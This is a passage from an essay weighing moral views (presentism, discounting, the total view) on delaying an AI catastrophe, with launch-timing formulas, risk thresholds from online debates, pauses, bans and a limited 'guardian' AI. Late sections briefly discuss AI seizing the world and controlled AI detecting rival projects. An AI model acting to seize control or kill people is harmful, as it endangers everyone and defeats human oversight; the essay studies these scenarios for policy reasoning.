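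More years could detract from what people have already achieved. Handfield cites Thomas Hurka, who observes that many people think Muhammad Ali's career would have been better without his last fights against Larry Holmes and Trevor Berbick. If people spent years 10 to 30 in decline and despair, someone who agreed with Hurka might think human history would have been better without those years. That seems a poor reason to refuse Ana twenty years of life. Handfield discusses the idea as a possible reason for an earlier end, but doesn't find the underlying view particularly plausible.

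Kaczmarek and Beard, who also defend pure time preference, argue that letting humanity die out would wrong people who made grave sacrifices for later generations. Fanciullo (2024) explains in *Why prevent human extinction?* that they think those sacrifices were worthwhile only if later people exist and have lives worth living.

A delay partly meets this condition. Someone who went hungry to pay for her grandchildren's education wanted them to have good lives, and they would get twenty more years. Someone who made sacrifices for humanity's distant future would get almost nothing of what she hoped for. But nobody in the running case can prevent the catastrophe, so people who secure the delay don't wrong her by failing to do more. Knutzen doubts that debts to the past help explain why extinction is bad.

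### The value of humanity itself

Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art and wonders of nature are. According to Fanciullo, Frick thinks that anyone who responds properly to this value will be disposed to ensure humanity's survival, preferably in a flourishing state. Delaying a catastrophe by twenty years would go some way towards this. Similarly, people might sensibly repair a cathedral even if the repair only delayed its collapse from ten years from now to thirty. But if the value of humanity's existence grows in proportion to its length, the delay adds very little. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and twenty years would extend its history by less than a hundredth of one percent.

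In later work, Scheffler says people have a reason to extend the chain of generations "into the indefinite future". Postponing the catastrophe to year 30 can't do that, because it adds less than one generation before the chain ends.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen's conservatism gives clearer support to a short delay. Cohen thought people have some reason to keep the particular valuable things that exist, even if better ones could replace them. The delay would keep existing languages, cities and traditions going for twenty more years. On Cohen's view, people would have a reason to want human civilisation to last longer even if AIs would go on to build an equally good one.

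Handfield doubts that preserving things has much weight apart from what people get out of them. He imagines saving the contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence from an asteroid that kills everyone, if one person must first be kicked hard in the shins. He doesn't think saving them would be worth the kick. During the twenty-year delay, people would still be alive to enjoy the paintings, but the welfare sums already include that enjoyment.

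Clifton begins *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* by asking "Why postpone human extinction?" The usual utilitarian answer is that postponement matters if it produces the greatest net sum of happiness. Clifton reports two objections. The first is that many people think we have reason to make existing people happy but no reason to create new happy people. The second is that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, yet only the loss of the utopia seems terrible.

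Clifton considers the alternative view that postponement matters because it keeps rational activity going. He argues that this view faces similar but stronger objections, such as that we have reason to make existing people rational but no reason to create new rational people. The view would also be an unreliable reason to delay AI, because if the AI that killed everyone could itself reason, rational activity would continue after year 10 even if AI were not delayed.

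Fanciullo objects to any view that gives humanity's survival a value beyond the welfare of future people. To adapt his argument to the running case, set aside everyone already alive, and suppose that each of the 2.65 billion people born during the delay has a life that is either barely worth living or barely not worth living. If only welfare counts, the delay is good when more than half of these lives are worth living. If humanity's survival has extra value, the delay could still be good when slightly fewer than half are, and anyone who holds that survival has this extra value must say how many fewer.

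If the delay becomes bad as soon as one life tips the balance of welfare from good to bad, the special value of humanity is no greater than the difference between one barely good life and one barely bad one. If it takes 100 million lives, it is hard to say why it shouldn't take 90 million or 110 million. Fanciullo thinks any particular number would be arbitrary. One reply is that over some range the two outcomes are only roughly equal, just as neither Einstein nor Bach was clearly the greater genius. Fanciullo answers that the limits of the range would be arbitrary too.

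The argument is less damaging than it looks. People who value both freedom and safety can't say exactly how much of one they would trade for the other, and nobody concludes that one of the two is worthless. In the running case, the added lives are good, so welfare and the value of humanity both favour the delay. But Fanciullo is right that nobody has said how large the extra value is, so it can't simply be added to the 135 or 186 billion life-years.

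### Whether more years are good at all

So far the added years have counted as good on balance. Scheffler points out that the end of humanity would also end torture, oppression and misery, and that it isn't immediately obvious whether this would outweigh the good that would be lost. Mogensen adds that even someone sure that humanity's survival is good needs to know how good it is before deciding what priority to give it.

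On some theories, any delay that creates people is likely to be bad. Negative utilitarianism, which counts only the reduction of suffering, treats a typical new life as a loss because every life contains suffering. A theory that judges a population by its worst-off member gives a similar result, since another 2.65 billion births can't improve the worst life anyone has already lived but might add a worse one. Handfield thinks pessimistic theories like these deserve much more credence than they usually get, though he sets them aside for most of his argument.

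The negative utilitarian should also regret Ana's extra years, since they will include some pain. By the same reasoning, it would be bad to rescue a drowning child who would go on to have a happy life with a few illnesses. Most people find that unbelievable, which is good evidence against the theory. A milder view is easier to defend, such as one that counts suffering three times as much as happiness. On that view, an added year is good when it contains more than three times as much happiness as suffering. Some people's extra years would then count against the delay, but probably not Ana's.

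Harm to animals raises a more serious doubt, because it doesn't depend on an extreme theory. Handfield suggests that humility might lead people to give less weight to their wish not to be the last generation, once they see how human survival harms other species. Following Lenman, he notes that anyone who opposes extinctions in order to protect biodiversity should make an exception for humans, who do more than any other species to reduce it. But he doesn't think it is good in itself for biodiversity to last as long as possible. If it were, bringing back the dinosaurs would seem desirable.

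Animal suffering is a better reason for concern than biodiversity, because it is bad for the animals themselves. The delay adds 186 billion years of human life, and it is bad on balance if the average person's way of living causes animals more harm in a year than the year is worth to her. Whether it does depends on how much animal suffering counts and on whether farmed animals have lives worth living. The value of the delay also depends on what the AI would do to animals, since a catastrophe that killed them too would end some good lives as well as some bad ones.

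Handfield accepts that as long as people can still improve future lives, the prospect of suffering is a reason to improve them rather than to end humanity. The same reply applies to animal suffering, because people could change how they farm and eat. If the catastrophe were prevented, even a reform that took a century could eventually make up for the harm done before it. In the running case, where the catastrophe is only postponed, a reform in year 12 would improve most of the added years, but one in year 28 would come too late to make much difference.

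## Choosing between buying time and ending the risk

Suppose a government can pay for only one of two plans. Plan A is the running example, in which the catastrophe is certain to come in year 30 instead of year 10. Plan B has a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe for good, but if it fails, everyone dies in year 10. Plan A gives Ana twenty more years for certain, while Plan B leaves her with a 99% chance of dying at 40.

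### Plan A against plan B

The last column of this table gives the chance of prevention at which plan B would be exactly as good as plan A.

| View | Plan A | Plan B | Chance at which B equals A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism, ordinary lifespans | 12.3 years per person | 0.3 years per person | 39% |
| Presentism, 1,400-year lives after prevention | 12.3 years per person | 10.9 years per person | 1.1% |
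| 3% discount rate | 11.1 discounted years of civilisation | 0.25 discounted years | 45% |
| Total view, billion-year future | 20 years of civilisation | 10 million years | 0.000002% |

Both presentist rows use a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. With ordinary lifespans, certain prevention would give each person alive today 31.2 more years on average, so a 1% chance of it adds about 0.3 years. With the UN life tables, the delay adds 16.3 years and the 1% chance of prevention adds 0.35, so the choice is the same.

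The second row assumes that if the catastrophe is prevented, a safe AI arrives in year 10 and lets people live another 1,400 years. About 78% of the people alive today would still be alive then, so certain prevention is worth 0.78 × 1,400, or about 1,090 years per person, and a 1% chance of it is worth 10.9 years. The plans are now close enough in value that lives of 1,600 years would make plan B the better choice. But someone who cared only about the first 500 of those years would value plan B at 3.3 years and clearly prefer plan A.

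In the third row, every year of civilisation counts, whoever is alive in it, but later years count for less. The years from 10 to 30 are worth 11.1 present years. An endless future starting at year 10 is worth only 24.7 present years, and 1% of that is 0.25.

On the total view, plan B is worth 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years, far more than the twenty years from plan A. Plan A is better on this view only if the future that plan B might save is shorter than 2,000 years, since 1% of 2,000 is 20. In Thorstad's constant-risk model, the expected future is that short if the risk from everything else is above about 5% a century. But even a one-in-500,000 chance of a billion safe years adds 2,000 years to the expected future. Someone who holds the total view should therefore choose plan A only if they are almost certain that humanity can never become safe.

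Plan A assumes that nobody uses the twenty years to make AI safer. If researchers had even a 1% chance of using that time to prevent the catastrophe, plan A would be better on the total view. That chance would make little difference to a presentist who expects ordinary lifespans. Two people who accept the total view can therefore disagree about a real delay because they disagree about what researchers would do with it.

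### One launch rule with two death rates

The same conflict appears when AI isn't certain to kill everyone and someone has to choose a launch date. Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites as a forerunner of his own, represents something close to the total view. In each year of waiting, other dangers have a chance *h* of wiping out humanity. A launch kills everyone with probability *p* and otherwise makes humanity safe for good. The only aim is to maximise the chance of reaching safety, so the years before the launch are given no value.

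Waiting another year has one benefit and one cost. The benefit is that *p* falls, by roughly *rp* if safety research reduces the risk at the continuous rate *r*. The cost is a chance *h* that humanity dies out while waiting, which matters only to the extent that the launch would have succeeded, so it comes to *h*(1 − *p*). Waiting is worthwhile as long as the benefit exceeds the cost. Setting the two equal gives the risk at which to launch:

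*p* = *h*/(*h* + *r*)

If other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction and the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch should happen when the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.9%.

Bostrom's timing formula can take the same form. In his notation, the launch should happen when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If *m*₁, the death rate after a successful launch, were zero, the formula would be Binder's rule with the yearly death rate of individuals in place of the yearly risk of extinction. With Bostrom's numbers, the formula gives a launch when the risk is about 19%.

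| | Total view | Presentism |
|---|---|---|
| What a year of waiting costs | A 0.1% chance that humanity dies out | The deaths of 2.5% of people alive today |
| Risk at launch, if it falls 10% a year | 0.9% | 19% |
| Wait from a 50% risk, if it falls 10% a year | 38 years | 9 years |
| Wait from a 50% risk, if it falls 1% a year | 170 years | None |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the first row. If Ana's grandfather dies before the launch, a presentist counts the centuries he might have lived as lost. On the total view, his death barely reduces the value of the future, because other people will live in those centuries unless humanity dies out.

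Using real death rates narrows the gap. With the UN life tables, a presentist would wait roughly 15 years and launch when the risk is about 10%. The total view's answer depends just as much on the background risk from other dangers. If that risk is 0.01% a year, someone who holds the total view would wait about 60 years and launch at a risk of 0.1%. A government that cared only about its own survival, and believed it had a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, would launch at a risk of about 9%.

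According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, delaying AI tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks together. Under Binder's rule, the risk from AI must also fall for delay to help. If that risk is 50% and other dangers add 0.1% a year, delay helps only if researchers remove more than a thousandth of the AI risk each year. If they remove none, the rule favors launching at once at any risk below 100%, because waiting only exposes humanity to other dangers. In the running case the risk is exactly 100%, so no launch date gives humanity a chance of reaching safety. The rule then gives no answer, and the choice depends on the value of the twenty years themselves.

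One commenter on Bostrom's paper wondered whether a presentist would ever launch. If a three-year wait is best for the people alive today, it might also be best for the people alive next year, and so on forever. That would happen only if the risk stayed the same. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years today and 8.4 years a year from now. Presentists who reconsidered every year would still launch a few years later than they first planned, because births keep the population younger than today's people will be by then.

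### The trade-offs people say they would accept

People often state the smallest yearly fall in risk that would justify waiting another year, rather than working out a launch date. In the examples above, that threshold is about 0.1 percentage points for the total view and about 2 percentage points for a presentist using Bostrom's numbers.

Barnett (2023), in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, suspected that many effective altruists would accept the deaths of 90% of humanity, for example from ageing, in return for a one-point cut in the risk of an AI catastrophe. He thinks this puts the human species far above actual human lives. Ryan Greenblatt replied that the moral disagreement would rarely change decisions, except perhaps about whether to pause AI or speed it up, and he estimated thresholds for several views:

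- People who give most weight to the distant future should go ahead once another year of delay would cut the risk by only 0.01 to 0.1 points.
- People who care only about existing humans, and for whom extra wealth and extra centuries matter less and less, should go ahead at about 1 point.
- Ordinary people's preferences might put the threshold about three times as high as for people focused on the distant future. Greenblatt had low confidence in this estimate.

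The thresholds describe how fast the risk is falling, not how large it is. Greenblatt pointed out that a threshold of 0.1 points could mean launching at a risk more than ten times that size. In Binder's model with a 10% yearly fall, the launch risk is about nine times the threshold. Greenblatt also thought ordinary people care about how large the risk is. He thought they might never want AI built if nobody could get the risk below 20%, because they mind dying in a catastrophe more than dying of old age.

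Barnett first read the thresholds as levels of risk, and answered that waiting until the total risk fell below 0.1% would be intolerable. After Greenblatt corrected him that they were yearly reductions in risk, he called the view more reasonable but said he would still set the threshold higher. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, it takes 59 years to reach 0.1%, but only 38 years to reach the point where it is falling by just 0.1 points a year.

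A participant in another online discussion put the threshold at 0.1 percentage points a year after taking everything into account, including wars and pandemics that might leave worse people in charge of AI. If the only harm from delay were the deaths in the meantime, they would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk by just 0.002 points. About 0.7% of people die each year, so this means treating extinction as 350 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive.

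Another participant replied that even 0.1 percentage points was too high, because no government would knowingly accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AI a year sooner. They put the level society would endorse nearer 0.01%. The first participant answered that governments already seem to accept large risks from nuclear weapons, and that people may judge speeding AI up by a year differently from declining to slow it down by a year, even if both have the same effect on the risk.

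A third position in that discussion was that the common-sense threshold is closer to 1 percentage point, because people spend far more on healthcare than on preventing extinction. But they also do little to prolong their own lives. One participant suggested starting from the 0.25% yearly death rate of Americans in their thirties, because people mind early deaths much more than deaths in old age. Halving that to allow for a preference for children gives a threshold of about 0.1 percentage points. Spending is weak evidence either way, since no one has offered voters a year of faster medical progress at a stated risk of extinction.

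### Does accepting 1% mean accepting extinction?

A critic of the 1-point threshold attributed it to people who care only about those alive today. The critic objected that following it consistently would probably cause human extinction within a hundred years. At a 1% risk every year, society would have only a 37% chance of surviving that long.

The critic assumes that society takes the 1% risk again every year. Someone with this threshold waits as long as each year cuts the risk by more than one percentage point, and then launches once. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, they launch at about 9.5% and don't gamble on AI again. Another participant answered the critic similarly. Apart from AI, few decisions trade human survival against much longer lives for people now living, so society won't face a hundred more like this one. People who want to live for a thousand years also have a selfish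 reason not to keep taking risks that will probably kill them first.

A fixed threshold can still lead to a bad decision, because smaller annual falls in risk are worth waiting for when the current risk is high. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a steady 0.9 points a year. The 1-point threshold would mean launching immediately, even though waiting twenty years would reduce the risk to 32%. Based on the UN life tables, that wait would raise the average life expectancy of people alive today from 700 years to about 800, so even a presentist should reject the threshold here.

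The critic's arithmetic also applies if there is no single launch. Bostrom acknowledges that superintelligence may arrive through many small advances and deployments, though he expects his conclusions to still hold. If each new generation of models carried a 1% risk, and companies released twenty generations because each seemed worth that risk, the total risk would be about 18%. A government should decide how much risk to accept over the whole series, and then estimate how much of that each release uses up.

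The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems. The participant who answered the critic thought that a threshold of 1 point would justify far more than society is likely to do, such as delaying vastly superhuman AI by about ten years. That participant saw only about a 7% chance that the real response would come close to what the threshold requires. People who disagree about whether to launch at a risk of 1% or 10% can still agree that launching at 40% would be much too early.

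### When the right view is uncertain

Someone unsure whether presentism or the total view is correct could treat this like any other uncertainty, by multiplying a plan's value on each view by the probability that the view is correct and adding the results.

Suppose a person thinks presentism is 99% likely to be right and the total view 1% likely. Under presentism with ordinary lifespans, plan A is better by 12 years for each of today's 8.3 billion people. Under the total view, if future populations are the same size, plan B is better by 10 million years for each of the same number of people. Weighted by probability, plan A's advantage is about 12 years per person and plan B's is about 100,000. Plan B stays ahead unless the probability of the total view is below about one in 830,000.

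Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord have argued that when enough future people are at stake, a person who maximises expected value across moral theories will generally tend to act as though the total view, or something close to it, were true, even without believing it. Under that approach, the choice depends on the enormous number of possible future people even for someone who came to presentism because they distrusted such numbers.

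One could resist this conclusion by denying that the two views share a unit of value. The sum treats a year of Ana's life as equally important on both views, which neither view requires. Suppose instead that, on each view, doing nothing scores 0 and the plan it ranks highest scores 1. On presentism, plan A then scores 1 and plan B about 0.02, while on the total view plan B scores 1 and plan A almost 0. Unless the two views are almost equally probable, the person should then choose the plan that the more probable view ranks higher. But these scores don't reflect how much is at stake, since they would hardly change if the future were a thousand times longer.

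The sum should also include other views with large stakes. If the average future life contained more bad than good on a theory that gives suffering heavy weight, that theory would also count against plan B by a margin of millions of years. The total view dominates only when it is more probable than opposing theories with stakes of the same size. Basing decisions on the distant future is also unusual, and Barnett observes that hardly anyone asks about the next several billion years except when arguing about AI.

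A moral parliament handles the conflict by bargaining. The person imagines a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates negotiate. A view's influence depends on how many delegates it has, so it doesn't gain power just because it involves huge quantities.

If plans A and B were the only options and presentists had 60% of the seats, a simple vote would always choose plan A. The total view's delegates would get nothing, however much they cared about the outcome. Bargaining works better when a compromise is available. Suppose a third plan offers a fifteen-year delay and a 0.9% chance of prevention. Presentists would value it at about 9.9 years per person, and the total view's delegates at about 9 million years of civilisation. If the alternative were a coin toss between plans A and B, presentists would expect only 6.3 years and the total view's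 delegates only 5 million, so both groups should support the third plan. The expected-value method would still choose plan B, because the third plan is worth a million years less than plan B on the total view.

The method matters less if presentists expect 1,400-year lives after prevention, because they then lose only 1.4 years per person by accepting plan B. A small concession elsewhere, such as more money for research on ageing, might persuade them. Before choosing a method, it is therefore worth finding out whether the disagreement is about ethics or about what AI medicine could do.

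### A short pause late in development

Someone who requires a cut in risk of 1 percentage point for each year of delay would accept a five-year pause only if it cut the risk by at least 5 points. At a threshold of 0.1 points a year, the pause would have to cut the risk by 0.5 points, and at 0.01, by 0.05 points. One participant in the discussions above thought that a well-timed pause of that length could halve the risk. Halving a 20% risk would cut it by 10 points, which would satisfy all three thresholds and just meet the 2 points a year implied by Bostrom's numbers. Someone could still reject the pause because they doubt it would reduce the risk that much, as Barnett does.

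If safety research speeds up once AGI exists, a late pause is attractive on both views, but they differ on when it should end. In Bostrom's five-year scenario, the presentist's pause ends after 1.3 years, when the risk is 20% and progress slows. Under Binder's rule, with a 0.1% yearly risk from everything else, the pause would continue despite the slower progress for roughly another sixty years, until the risk was about 5%.

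No single company could hold out that long. A leading developer could gain a few months by using up its lead, which would suit a presentist fairly well. Someone who holds the total view would also value those months, but mainly as a chance for companies or governments to agree on a longer wait. The thresholds also apply to very short waits. To be worthwhile, Anthropic's planned 14-day wait would have to cut the risk by only 0.004 points at a threshold of 0.1 points a year, or by 0.04 points at a threshold of 1 point a year.

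A late pause is a poor substitute for plan A, because it adds only months or a few years to anyone's life if the catastrophe is certain. People who think safety research is hopeless should want a longer delay that starts before anyone has built the dangerous system.

### An open-ended ban

A ban with no end date best suits presentists who are nearly sure that AI would kill everyone, and people who discount the distant future steeply and put the risk at 50% or higher. Both groups gain from each added year and expect to lose little by giving up AI medicine.

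The total view can support a long ban, but not a permanent one if other dangers remain. Suppose the risk from AI is 50% and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. Over about 690 years, those other dangers would have a 50% chance of wiping out humanity. Launching immediately would therefore be at least as good as waiting that long, even if the eventual launch were perfectly safe. With realistic progress in safety research, the best wait is much shorter.

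Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that further progress can lower existing risks. This argument applies most strongly to a ban that stops progress in general. A ban limited to the most powerful AI could let vaccines, disease monitoring and other protections keep improving. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends developing protective technology before dangerous technology, which also helps a ban. In Binder's model, halving the danger from everything other than AI lengthens the best wait from 38 years to 44 and cuts the risk at launch from 0.9% to 0.5%.

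Some supporters of a ban don't want it to last forever. Bostrom writes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with help from a team of genetically engineered geniuses. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also lists cognitive enhancement as something that could make AI less dangerous. If enhancement takes decades, this plan suits the total view much better than presentism, because many people alive today would die before the enhanced researchers were ready.

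A ban needs some way to end when AI becomes safe enough. One option is to let companies launch AGI once it meets set safety standards. Bostrom thinks this might in theory be better than an outright ban, but doubts that anyone could write sensible standards precisely enough. A ban that nobody can lift is a serious danger for presentists who expect very long lives, while those who expect ordinary lifespans would lose much less from it.

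The harshness of a ban also matters differently on each view. Someone in an online discussion argued that making life much worse might be worth considering if it secured the whole future, but obviously not if it added only three years. If everyone would otherwise die in year 10, a ban that added three years but made all thirteen years a quarter worse would leave Ana slightly worse off. The same person considered destroying the world's computers, or limiting them to what was available in 1999. That would be a clear loss for anyone hoping that humanity will settle the stars, but not necessarily for someone who expects to have only ten years left. A likely reply is that governments able to agree on destroying every computer could probably agree on the less drastic step of not building superintelligence.

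### Using a limited AI to hold off more dangerous ones

Another way to buy time is to build an AI that prevents anyone from launching a more dangerous one. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes an ambitious version, in which people who fear that a machine will seize the world and destroy humanity try to build one that seizes the world first without destroying humanity. She thinks it is worth considering the alternative of trying to stop people from building such machines at all, at least while it is unclear how dangerous they are.

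A more modest version would use AI systems at or slightly below the level of top human experts, under close human control, to help with safety research, detect secret projects and find flaws in other systems. The participant who suggested delaying vastly superhuman AI for ten years had something like this in mind, and thought the controlled systems might also prevent many ordinary deaths in the meantime.

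Using limited AI systems while delaying the most dangerous AI especially appeals to presentists, because it keeps some of the benefits. If the limited systems halved the death rate Bostrom uses, from 2.5% a year to 1.25%, a presentist starting from a 50% risk would wait 15 years instead of 9 and launch at a risk of 10% instead of 19%. On the total view, the lower death rate would hardly change the best launch date, and the limited systems would help mainly by speeding up safety research or reducing other dangers.

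The guardian system, a limited AI, might itself cause the catastrophe. Suppose superintelligence would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the guardian has a 1% chance of doing so before then. On the total view, the guardian is worth building only if it lowers the later risk to below about 9.1%. If it only postponed the launch, the later risk would stay at 10% and the total risk would rise to 10.9%.

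In the running case, people have much more reason to take the chance. If everyone were otherwise certain to die in year 10, a presentist who expected ordinary lifespans should accept up to a 58% chance that the guardian would kill everyone today in return for postponing the catastrophe to year 30. If people could wait until just before year 10 to use the guardian, any chance of success would be worth taking, because everyone would be about to die anyway.
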